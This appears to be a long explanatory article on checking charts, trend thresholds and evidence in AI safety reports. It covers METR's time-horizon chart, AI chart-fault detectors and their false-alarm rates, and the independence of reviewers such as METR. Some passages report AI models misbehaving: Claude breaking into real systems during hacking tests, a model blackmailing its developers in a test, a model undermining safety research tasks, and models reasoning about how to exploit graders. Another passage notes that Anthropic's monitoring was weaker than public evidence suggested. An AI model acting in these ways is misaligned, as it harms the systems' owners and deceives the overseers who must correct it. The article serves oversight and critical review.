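Anthropic changed the wording of its threshold in July 2026. According to Cotra's summary, the new threshold requires observed or expected progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and the increase must be plausibly attributable to AI. A chart of past models can show that the rate has doubled, but not whether the company expects it to.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and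 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". With a confidence interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8, the data can't distinguish 1.97 from 2.03.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

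News reports can separate such a result from its limits. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) opens by saying that the company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but doesn't mention until further down that the estimate covered well-specified tasks.

### METR's chart of task length

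METR also publishes a widely shared chart of models' "time horizons". METR gives models tasks that people have done and uses the time people took as a measure of difficulty. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the model works for 12 hours, or that it can reliably do any job that takes a person that long.

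The chart uses a log scale because horizons have grown from minutes to many hours and steady doubling appears as a straight line on that scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives three approximate values, which look very different on a log axis than on a linear one.

| Model and date | Time horizon | Height on a linear axis, 0 to 12 hours | Height on a log axis, 1 to 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
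| Claude Opus 3, March 2024 | 4 minutes | 0.6% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, a year later | 1.5 hours | 12.5% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, another year later | 12 hours | 100% | 95% |

On the linear axis, nearly 90 percent of the rise comes in the second year, so progress seems to accelerate sharply. On the log axis, more of the rise comes in the first year, so progress seems to slow down. The log axis is better for judging the growth rate, and the linear axis for judging how much more work a model can take on. The horizon doubled about every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second, but three rounded values from different kinds of model are too few to establish a slowdown.

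A log scale also makes wide error bars look narrow. Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028 and predicted a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that interval is more than 11 times the bottom, but the interval would fill only about a third of a log axis that covers a thousandfold range.

METR released an updated chart in November 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review that people had often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures were complex. The new tasks address a common misreading that progress on tasks with automatic checks carries over to all work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were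 also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Ho and colleagues found that their index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon. A straight line on the index therefore means that the length of tasks models can do is growing exponentially, multiplying by about 7.6 each year at the rate they measured. Even a steady rise in the index could bring a dangerous ability within reach quickly.

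Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant acceleration. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. Anthropic had also pointed to causes other than AI to explain Mythos Preview's result. Without the benchmarks and dates behind each index, readers can't tell whether the two companies progressed differently or only measured progress differently.

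### What to ask about a trend chart

A reviewer can put the same questions to any developer that uses a trend to judge a threshold:

1. What slope ratio does each plausible breakpoint give, and where does the breakpoint fall if software chooses it?
2. How many models and how many months does the later line cover?
3. Does a single jump fit the data as well as a lasting change in slope?
4. Which models did the developer leave out, and do the dates refer to public release or to first internal use?
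5. How many of the benchmarks can still distinguish the newest models, and what happens to the slope ratio when the developer removes each group of benchmarks?
6. Did other developers' models speed up at the same time?
7. What result would the developer have accepted as a doubling, and did it write this down before fitting the lines?
8. Which evidence about the cause is unpublished, and has anyone outside the company seen it?

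A developer could answer the first five questions with one table of recalculated slope ratios. Making the table would require little more than the index values and dates the developer already has, and unreleased models could be labeled by number, as METR did.

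## Using software and AI models to find chart faults

A reviewer who spent five minutes measuring and comparing each chart in a 150-chart report would need more than 12 hours, not counting any search for missing data. Software can do part of this work, but how much depends on whether the reviewer has the code behind the charts, only an image of each one, or the whole report.

### Three kinds of tool

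Rule-based checkers, or linters, compare the code or data behind a chart with a list of rules. Other systems start from an image of the chart, recover the numbers along its axes, and apply rules or a trained classifier to them. The third option is to give a general AI model a picture or a whole PDF and ask what is wrong with it.

| Tool | Input | Who could use it on a system card | Main weakness |
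|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | The chart's code or data | The developer | Finds only faults that someone has written a rule for |
| Axis reader | An image of the chart | Anyone | One misread label can spoil the later checks |
| General AI model | An image or the whole report | Anyone | Many false alarms |

Rules are precise but literal. Tonglet and colleagues' linter treats a vertical axis as truncated if it starts above zero. This rule would flag a trend chart that has a good reason to start elsewhere, and it would miss the axes in Anthropic's behavioral audit that stop short of the maximum score. Another rule flags any numerical axis with unequal steps between tick values so, applied as written, it would flag every log scale. The linter has no rule for bars that don't match their labels, because that fault isn't visible in the axis values.

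### Results on Misviz

With 2,604 charts and 12 fault types, Misviz is the largest open test of these tools on real charts. Of its 1,791 faulty charts, 964 came from the WTF Visualizations gallery, 353 from the collection by Lo and colleagues, and 474 from the Reddit forum for bad charts. Crowdworkers with PhDs labeled the Reddit charts. Their agreement was only moderate (0.53 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect), so some of the labels the tools had to match are debatable.

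Tonglet and colleagues gave each AI model an image and definitions of the 12 faults. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The table shows the two best models, the best open-weight model, and two tools that relied on an axis reader.

| Tool | Faulty charts flagged | Flags that were correct | Faulty charts with every fault named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 90.1% | 86.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.3% | 84.5% | 53.6% |
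| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.5% | 76.6% | 26.5% |
| Trained classifier with axis reader | 92.0% | 74.6% | 12.3% |
| Linter with axis reader | 20.4% | 63.1% | 6.6% |

The figures in the second column are less impressive than they look, because about 69 percent of the test charts were faulty. A tool that flagged every chart would have been right about 69 percent of the time. The share of sound charts that a tool wrongly flags is more informative. Calculated from the published figures, it was about 32 percent for o3 and 39 percent for GPT-4.1.

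The linter did much better on synthetic charts, which the team generated from real data tables with at most one known fault each. On these charts, 98.7 percent of its flags were correct, but it found only half of the faulty charts because it has rules for only six of the 12 faults. The rules worked when the axis reader supplied the right numbers, but the axis reader failed on real charts, whose designs vary more. Developers have the code and data for their own charts, so they don't need an axis reader. They could run a linter on every figure before publication and expect few false alarms if the rules suit their charts.

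The team examined 30 of GPT-4.1's wrong answers on Misviz. In 14 of them, the model had misapplied a definition, for example by reporting two vertical axes when a chart only had several lines. In another 10, it had misjudged the size of a bar or pie slice. Errors in judging size are more worrying for a reviewer, because catching the most common fault in Misviz requires comparing sizes with labels. The model also failed on some images because they contained more than four charts. A reviewer who uses a model like this should crop figures into single panels and still measure the bars on important charts.

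A model that correctly flags a chart may still not show the reviewer where the fault is. When the team asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B to draw a box around each fault, its boxes overlapped with human-drawn ones by only 13.1 percent on average.

### Why a good score on synthetic charts can mislead

Jan Zimny, one of Tonglet's colleagues, built an earlier detector for a master's thesis submitted in May 2025 and trained it on synthetic bar, line and pie charts. The best version scored 0.782 on synthetic charts it had not seen, but no version scored above 0.188 on real charts from Misviz.

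These scores are macro-average F1 scores. For each type of fault:

precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

recall = faults found ÷ all faults present

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that never gives a correct flag. The macro-average is the plain mean of the F1 scores for all categories, including "no fault", so a rare fault counts as much as a common one. A score of 0.188 therefore doesn't mean the detector was right 19 percent of the time.

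| Category | F1 on synthetic charts | F1 on real charts |
|---|---|---|
| Marks that don't match their values | 0.553 | 0.519 |
| Truncated axis | 0.559 | 0.305 |
| 3D effects | 1.000 | 0.142 |
| No fault | 0.547 | 0.107 |
| Axis range too broad or too narrow | 0.792 | 0.054 |
| Inconsistent tick intervals | 0.593 | 0.000 |

About a third of the charts in Misviz have mismatched marks, so a program that reported this fault for every chart would score about 0.5 on it. The first row is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the detector held up well on this fault.

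Zimny looked at 113 of the wrong answers and found many charts unlike any in the training data, such as horizontal bars and 3D pies. Real images also had text and clutter around the chart, and in one case the axis reader misread a nameplate as axis labels. System cards have house styles with small panels, error bars and long captions, and none of these test collections consists of charts from safety reports. A high score on other charts is therefore weak evidence that a tool will work on those in system cards.

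### Step-by-step prompts

Das and Mueller (2025), in *MisVisFix*, reported much better results with two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5. Their system first extracts the data from the image. It then prompts the models to examine the chart type, axes, colors and data in turn, and gives them a list of all 74 faults from the catalogue by Lo and colleagues. On 450 charts, 94 percent of its flags were correct and it found 98 percent of the faults, for an F1 score of 0.96. The same models scored 0.69 without the structured prompts.

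VizLinter, a rule-based checker, scored 0.61, but only on the roughly 35 percent of charts whose code Das and Mueller could recreate by hand. Such a checker is therefore of little use to someone who has only the finished image.

The 0.96 probably overstates what a reviewer of system cards would get. Four in five of the test charts were faulty, and they came from the same collection that had produced the list of faults in the prompt. When Tonglet and colleagues used that collection, they had to discard images that named the fault or showed a corrected version beside the faulty one, since these would make a test easier. The system also scored 0.93 on selective data, a fault that is usually invisible in the image. Somebody had already noticed the selective data in the collection's examples, so they are probably the obvious cases.

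A different kind of experiment also supports extracting the data first. Mahbub and colleagues asked models an ordinary question about each chart, such as how large a difference was, without asking them to look for faults. The models answered on a seven-point scale, and the researchers measured how much further from the truth the answers were for the misleading version of a chart than for the faithful one.

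Charts with an upside-down axis caused the most error, adding an average of 1.97 points for GPT-4o and 2.19 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 0.18 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Truncated axes added 0.38 points for GPT-4o and made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study came out in July 2026 but tested models from 2024 and 2025. If someone asked one of the weaker models to summarize a system card, the model could repeat a chart's false impression as fact.

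The researchers then had the models write out the chart's axes and values before answering, without hinting that the chart might mislead. Across all the faults, this cut the added error from 0.50 to 0.26 points for GPT-4o and from 0.10 to 0.02 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It slightly increased the error for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sometimes extracted the wrong values and sometimes identified a fault correctly but didn't account for it in its answer. A reviewer can use the same method and compare the extracted values with the printed ones before reading the model's verdict.

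### Faults that aren't there

The most recent detection results come from *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, June 2026), which tested three models from late 2025 on 2,855 misleading charts and on 285 charts whose faults had been removed by editing the code. Each model received a list of faults with definitions and was told to return an empty list if it found nothing wrong.

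| Model | False faults named on 285 corrected charts | Average per corrected chart | Average per misleading chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 250 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 418 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 625 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The models reported about as many false faults on misleading charts as on corrected ones, or slightly fewer, so the number of faults a model reports is a poor guide to whether a chart has a real problem.

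The same models beat typical human scores on a test of reading values and trends from charts, so poor chart reading doesn't explain these results. Opus 4.5 scored lowest of the three on that test, partly because the grading script misread its long answers, yet it was the best at finding faults. High scores on chart-reading benchmarks, which developers also publish in system cards, don't show that a model can find faults in a chart.

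Some of the false faults are matters of taste. Across the three models, the most common complaint was that something in the chart was too small, which Seto and colleagues acknowledge is subjective. Opus 4.5's most common false complaint was cherry-picking, which an image alone can rarely prove. All three models also did poorly at recognizing real cherry-picking in line charts. A model's complaint about cherry-picking is therefore at most a reason to look for the developer's filter rules and task counts.

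The researchers left out two faults, missing data and hidden uncertainty, because charts with these faults did not look misleading without an accompanying question. Misviz also leaves out faults of reasoning. These tests therefore give little idea of how well AI models would find omitted trials or missing error bars in a safety report.

Newer models may well make fewer mistakes. To show it, a test would need to include many sound charts and publish the false-alarm rate.

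### False alarms in a report with 150 charts

Most charts in a system card are presumably sound, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem than in Misviz. Suppose that a report has 150 charts and that 5 of them are faulty. On average:

correct flags = hit rate × 5

false flags = false-alarm rate × 145

The number of faulty charts and all the rates below are assumptions. The rates in the first row match o3's results on Misviz, and the others are illustrative.

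| Assumed hit rate | Assumed false-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 4.5 | 46.4 | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 4.5 | 14.5 | 24% |
| 90% | 3% | 4.5 | 4.4 | 51% |
| 60% | 3% | 3.0 | 4.4 | 41% |

At the rates in the first row, 87 percent of o3's flags were correct on Misviz, but only 9 percent would be correct here. The share falls because a much larger proportion of the charts here are sound, so the same false-alarm rate produces more false flags for each correct one. With a 90 percent hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 3 percent for half the flags to be correct.

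Even the tool in the first row could save time. Checking its 51 flagged charts at five minutes each would take a little over four hours, compared with 12 and a half for all 150. The tool would miss an average of one fault in every two reports. That may be acceptable for benchmark charts on office work, but a reviewer should check the decision charts by hand whether or not the tool flags them.

The table counts each flagged chart once, but a model may report several faults in the same chart. At the rates Seto and colleagues measured on corrected charts, Opus 4.5 would report about 127 nonexistent faults in the 145 sound charts, and Gemini 3 Flash would report about 318.

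Using two models and keeping only the charts that both flag should reduce false alarms. If two models with the rates in the first row made independent errors, both would flag about 4 faulty charts and 15 sound ones. But models tend to share errors, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

### Opus 4.6 and the mislabeled honesty chart

Claude Opus 4.6 did better in April 2026, when it flagged both mislabeled charts in the Claude Mythos Preview card. A reader had uploaded the whole PDF with only a general request to check the plots, and the model listed the honesty chart as the first problem.

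The reader acknowledged that sorting through a long list of false positives can be a chore. The reader's solution was to have the model rank its concerns and then to check at least the top three, which had proved worthwhile in several projects. This works only if the model ranks real faults above false ones. If the 51 flags in the first row of the table were in random order, the top three would contain 0.3 real faults on average.

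This was a single success, on a fault the reader already knew about, and the reader didn't report how many of the other flags were wrong. But Opus 4.6 had an advantage over the models in the Misviz tests, which saw only cropped images. It had the surrounding text as well as the charts, so it could detect that the honesty chart's caption contradicted the paragraph below it.

A reviewer can give an AI model a narrow request, such as to list every figure whose caption and text disagree about which tested model did best, and to quote both passages. Each flag would then take seconds to check, so the reviewer could tolerate many more false ones.

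### When a developer's own model reviews its report

Developers can also have an AI model review a report before they publish it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview access to internal discussions and had it review the alignment assessment in the Opus 4.8 card. The review has its own section of about two pages, in a chapter of more than 70 pages.

This kind of review is potentially valuable because the model can read internal discussions, so it could point out a concern that staff raised privately but the chapter left out or played down. An outsider with only the finished card could not do this. However, readers can't compare the review with the discussions, and they depend on the developer to choose the material, write the request and publish the full answer. Criticism in such a review therefore deserves more weight than praise, since a company has little reason to publish a false complaint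 about itself.

Another problem is that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 are both versions of Claude, so they may share blind spots from similar training. Mythos Preview was also reviewing results that involved itself, because Anthropic concluded in the card that Opus 4.8 had a similar alignment profile to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic called its best-aligned model. A model from another company would avoid both problems, but Anthropic would have to show its internal discussions to a competitor's system.

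An AI model can review an alignment assessment without seeing its charts. From the text alone, it can judge whether the argument is sound and complete. It could also catch a caption that contradicts a paragraph, but it could not tell whether a bar had the right height or where an axis began. A developer that presents an AI review as a check on its figures should therefore state whether the model saw the finished pages and which figures it examined.

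The developer could also measure how accurate the reviewing model is. Before the review, staff could swap two model names in one figure, change a bar's height in another and reverse the claim in a third figure's caption. The developer could then publish the share of these planted faults that the reviewing model found and the share of sound figures it flagged. Readers need both rates for the false-alarm calculation.

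The review also covered only one chapter, so it could miss errors in the others. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected a description of a token limit in the capabilities chapter. The two mislabeled charts in the Mythos Preview card were in its alignment assessment, and checking the captions against the text could have caught them. Opus 4.6 had been out for two months by then, so Anthropic could have given it the reader's request before publishing the card.

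## How reviewers of safety reports differ from ordinary readers

Most experiments on misleading charts test people who know nothing about the data and have no stake in what it shows. Reviewers of safety reports usually know more, and some can ask the developer for missing results. They may also have a job, an investment or a source of information to lose if they complain about what they find.

### Who the reviewers are

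| Reviewer | What they know | What they can see | What finding a fault means for them | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | How the company ran each test | Nearly everything, including abandoned runs | A better report, but perhaps a delayed release and annoyed colleagues | What the company approves |
| Paid or invited outside evaluators | Evaluation methods | What the developer agrees to share | A stronger reputation, at some risk to future access | Their conclusions, often after the developer has checked the text |
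| Government institutes | Evaluation methods and security threats | Their own test results, sometimes from before release | Credibility, but they may need the developer's cooperation next time | Their own reports, or a summary in the developer's system card |
| Academics | Statistics, charts or the subject of the test, seldom all three | The public report | A publication | Anything based on public material |
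| Independent commentators | Varies widely | The public report | More readers, and no access to lose | Anything based on public material |
| Rival developers | The tests, from running them on their own models | The public report and their own results | A commercial advantage, but also closer scrutiny of their own charts | What their lawyers allow, though readers may suspect their motives |
| Investors | Finance, and seldom evaluations | The public report and securities filings | A loss avoided, or a loss on shares they already own | Anything based on public material, though many prefer to keep it to themselves |

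No reviewer in the table has both complete data and complete freedom to publish. An employee may know that a colleague chose a filter after seeing the results but can't say so in public, and a blogger who could publish that fact has no way to find it out. Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, reviewed the 186-page public version of the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report* and presumed that Anthropic had not left out the worst of its evidence without saying so.

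Developers occasionally publish their own employees' reviews of a safety report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic released it with two reviews, one from METR and one by its employees Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. Internal reviewers can ask a colleague about a missing run, but they work for the company whose conclusions they are judging.

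Preparing material for outside reviewers can also expose an omission before they read it. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff assembling material for METR later found transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. A reader of the July announcement could not have known that the first search was incomplete.

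### How much expertise protects

Quantitative training gives little protection against being misled by a truncated axis. In experiments on bar graphs, Yang and colleagues compared PhD students in quantitative fields with PhD students in the humanities. Truncation made differences look larger to both groups. The quantitative students were slightly more resistant, but only when the researchers had not warned participants about truncated axes.

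Knowledge of the subject may help more. Beattie and Jones (2002) showed people pairs of financial graphs, with distortions of 5 to 50 percent, to find the smallest difference that readers notice. People with less financial understanding seemed most at risk of being misled. The researchers concluded that company reports should not contain graphs with distortions above 10 percent. They measured only perception, and left open whether distorted graphs also change decisions.

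The two results are compatible. Someone who knows a company's business has some idea of how large a change in profit is plausible, which a general ability to read graphs doesn't provide. People with more financial understanding may also have been more careful with numbers. None of these experiments tested people who review AI safety reports, so nobody knows how large the effect would be for them.

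Research experience doesn't reliably help with error bars either. Published scientists, data scientists and professors have all misread them in studies.

Reading the numbers correctly may not be enough. Participants in Correll's third experiment did so and still judged the change to be more severe when the axis was truncated. A reviewer can get around this by taking the values from a table and writing down how large the difference is and whether it matters before opening the chart. If the chart then makes the difference seem much larger or smaller, they have a reason to check the axis. This takes a minute or two per chart and can work even if the reviewer is susceptible to the illusion.

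### Knowing charts and knowing tests

A reviewer who is good at reading charts may know little about how developers run evaluations. For example, Transformer's *Against the METR graph* raises an objection to METR's chart of time horizons that nobody could find by examining the axes. METR acknowledges that about 34 percent of the tasks in HCAST, the collection behind much of the chart, have public solutions, so models may have seen the answers during training.

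That 34 percent is 64 tasks, but METR's benchmark used only 97 tasks from the collection. From these figures alone, between 0 and 64 of the 97, or up to 66 percent, could have public solutions. The critic tried to narrow the range by using METR's public code to work out which families of tasks METR had included, a check that a specialist in data visualization would probably not have thought to make.

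People who build a test often know its weaknesses best. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the time-horizon work's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements to some extent and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

An independent critique of the Claude Opus 4.8 system card is an example of the reverse problem. The critic clearly understands evaluations and raises serious questions about Anthropic's use of AI models as judges. But the critic also says that successful attacks during computer use rose fourfold from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 with safeguards on, and complains that Anthropic gave the increase too little attention.

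This test had only 14 cases, so the difference between the two models may not be statistically significant. The result deserved attention, but 14 cases are far too few to support a figure as precise as "fourfold". A statistician who knew nothing about prompt injection would have first asked how many cases there were.

A team reviewing a decision chart therefore needs both kinds of knowledge, and they may have to come from two people.

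### Graphs in company annual reports

The developer usually draws the charts in its own safety report, so it matters whether companies tend to draw charts in their own favor. Accounting researchers have studied this in annual reports. Beattie and Jones (1992) examined the 1989 reports of 240 large UK companies. The average report had 5.9 graphs, and 65 percent of the companies graphed at least one key financial variable.

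Companies that had performed well were significantly more likely to use financial graphs. Thirty percent of the financial graphs were materially distorted, and the average exaggeration was 10.7 percent.

Researchers in this field usually measure distortion with the graph discrepancy index, which Mather, Mather and Ramsay (2005), in *An investigation into the measurement of graph distortion in financial reports*, trace to Tufte's lie factor:

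graph discrepancy index = 100 × (lie factor − 1)

An index of 0 means the chart is drawn faithfully. In an example from the Journal of Accountancy, the axis starts at $200. The amount rises from $204 to $208, or 1.96 percent, while the bar grows from 4.1 to 8.25 centimeters, or 101.2 percent, which gives an index of about 5,060.

By comparison, an average of 10.7 percent is small, but it is slightly above the 10 percent limit that Beattie and Jones later recommended. If the average includes the faithful graphs, the distorted ones must have averaged around 36 percent.

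The 10 percent limit allows almost no truncation in bar charts. If the first score is 80, the axis can start no higher than about 7. Many charts that readers would consider reasonable would exceed the limit.

Mather and colleagues criticized the index as a measure of distortion and pointed out that researchers had paid little attention to its robustness. The index catches exaggerated growth, which a company with rising profits might want to show. It is weaker for checking safety reports because it is 0 for correctly proportioned bars, even when the axis is so wide that a reader could miss an increase.

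Later research suggests that choosing favorable graphs and drawing them badly don't always go together. *Graph Usage in Financial Reports* (Bastardo, 2015), a student project, examined every company listed on the Lisbon stock exchange in 2013. It found no evidence that companies chose graphs selectively, but measurement distortion was pervasive. Studies over several decades have found improperly constructed graphs in 26 to 52 percent of annual reports, although the numbers printed on the graphs were almost always accurate.

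### How far the comparison holds for AI developers

An AI developer is in much the same position as the companies Beattie and Jones studied. It chooses which results to chart, draws the charts itself and benefits if readers are impressed. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so those readers now include investors.

Good performance is harder to define in a safety report than in a financial report, where every company wants its profit to rise. A high score on a hacking test can worry a regulator, support a developer's own warnings about AI, and impress a customer who wants to find flaws in software.

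Readers of annual reports can also check a graph against financial statements that an outside auditor has examined, even if nobody audited the graph. Readers of safety reports lack this safeguard because the tables in a system card usually come from the developer's own tests. A chart that matches its table may still repeat an error.

The link between good performance and the use of graphs could also be innocent, since a company may simply have more to say about a good year. Leaving out a graph in a bad year is less serious if the figures appear prominently elsewhere.

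Researchers could look for the same pattern in a series of system cards. For every safety result, they would record whether it was better or worse than the previous model's and whether the developer put it in a chart, a table or only in the text. If improvements appeared in charts much more often than setbacks of similar importance, AI developers would be choosing charts much as the British companies did.

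The main obstacle is that only a handful of companies publish long system cards, whereas Beattie and Jones could compare 240 companies in one year. Results from one company's cards also aren't independent, because the same staff may reuse the same template for every release. A study could therefore show that Anthropic, for instance, favored good news in its charts without showing that AI developers in general do.

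### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR usually discloses what a developer showed it and how much control the developer had over the published text. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote a summary that appeared in Anthropic's system card. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The table compares the terms for both with those for GPT-5 and for METR's November review of another part of the August report.

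| METR's work | What METR received | The developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | Access to the model and sensitive information from OpenAI | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post |
| Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of access to the model | Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR signed off on the final text |
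| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could redact or veto the review but did neither |
| Review of the automated research section, November 2026 | The private version of the report and extensive other non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions |

A company's lawyers may need to check a post for confidential information, but its communications staff are responsible for its public image. The GPT-5 disclosure shows that OpenAI could have blocked METR's post if it disliked the findings, though not that OpenAI changed any of them.

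Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review as relatively lightweight, because they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

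The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since describing what the monitoring missed could help someone evade it. But even a careful reader of the public version would have formed too favorable a view of the monitoring.

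These findings concern the evidence and the argument. Redrawing every chart in the public version would not have revealed any of them.

METR's other reviews had mixed results. In March, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had "generally clearly represented" the evidence in its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

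When a developer redacts evidence, as Anthropic did in METR's November assessment, a reviewer who has seen the missing parts can still tell readers whether they matter. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but that is better than having no statement about the omissions.

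### Whether METR is independent enough

Anthropic began giving METR staff employee-like access in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, so the company wants outsiders to examine it and publish their reasoning. Evaluators must have expertise in testing advanced models, hold no equity in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR staff received this access, along with company hardware and a place to work, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). According to its headline, Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis.

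Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have a conflict of interest.

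METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic suggests that these ties don't make it uncritical. It is also unlikely to withhold criticism for money, because it wasn't paid for the Mythos 5.1 evaluation and its *Updates* lists about $71 million in funding commitments from six months of 2026. But Gyges is right about the access. If Anthropic withdrew it after a damaging review, METR would lose the evidence that makes its reviews more informative than those of outside critics.

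All the reviews so far have agreed that the current risk is fairly low, or at least have not called for an immediate halt. They therefore provide little evidence of what would happen if METR concluded that a major release should not go ahead.

### Critics with only the public documents

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It says outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because these depend on Anthropic's internal software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. Simula found similar practices across the industry. It judged that Anthropic disclosed more than the other two companies about comparisons with competitors and about test answers in training data, but Anthropic had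 stopped disclosing some details about the training data.

Simula's sharpest criticism is that Anthropic reported Mythos 5's setbacks quietly, under a reassuring headline. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Anthropic reported in the card, the model was about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks. It was also less resistant to prompt injection and handled self-harm risks less well. The researchers found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

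That is close to what Beattie and Jones looked for in annual reports, except that it concerns headlines rather than graphs. A reviewer should also ask for the rates and the number of cases behind "seven times". None of the findings in Simula's summary is about how Anthropic drew a chart.

In 2025, AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, criticized developers for failing to explain what their evaluation results meant. It wanted companies to report the results and say how they interpreted them. It also wanted better elicitation and some hard accountability, but acknowledged these would take more resources. It limited its criticism to evaluations of dangerous capabilities because companies said their safety conclusions depended on them. A reviewer picks out decision charts the same way, by looking for the ones a company's safety conclusions depend on.

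A reader responded to one critic that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 had only a few lines about a widely reported test in which the model blackmailed its developers. The critic replied that it was not obvious what further details would help, but that Anthropic could clarify a great deal about its capability tests. Anthropic later published a longer study of the blackmail. The exchange shows why news coverage is a poor guide to which results a reviewer should examine first.

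The critic of the Opus 4.8 card mostly questioned whether the tests measured what Anthropic intended. In about 0.1 percent of training episodes, the model wrote in its reasoning about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Even an accurate chart of that rate would leave out anything the model didn't write down. In the model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs of some awareness of a grader in around 5 percent of the episodes it sampled, and signs of adapting to exploit the grader in about 0.5 percent. These rates measure different things, and Anthropic considered some of the cases harmless.

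The critic also objected that Opus 4.7 had summarized its successor's training transcripts and scored some of the successor's tests. Anthropic had checked whether an AI judge was more lenient when told that Claude had written the answers. The critic replied that two related models could make the same mistake without knowing whose answers they were judging.

Anthropic had also changed the definition of CB-2, its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The new definition depends on whether a model could replace world-leading specialists, whereas the old one depended on whether it could help people create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the critic thought it made the threshold harder to reach. If a developer draws a threshold line at the same height in two reports, a reviewer should check that its definition has also stayed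 the same.

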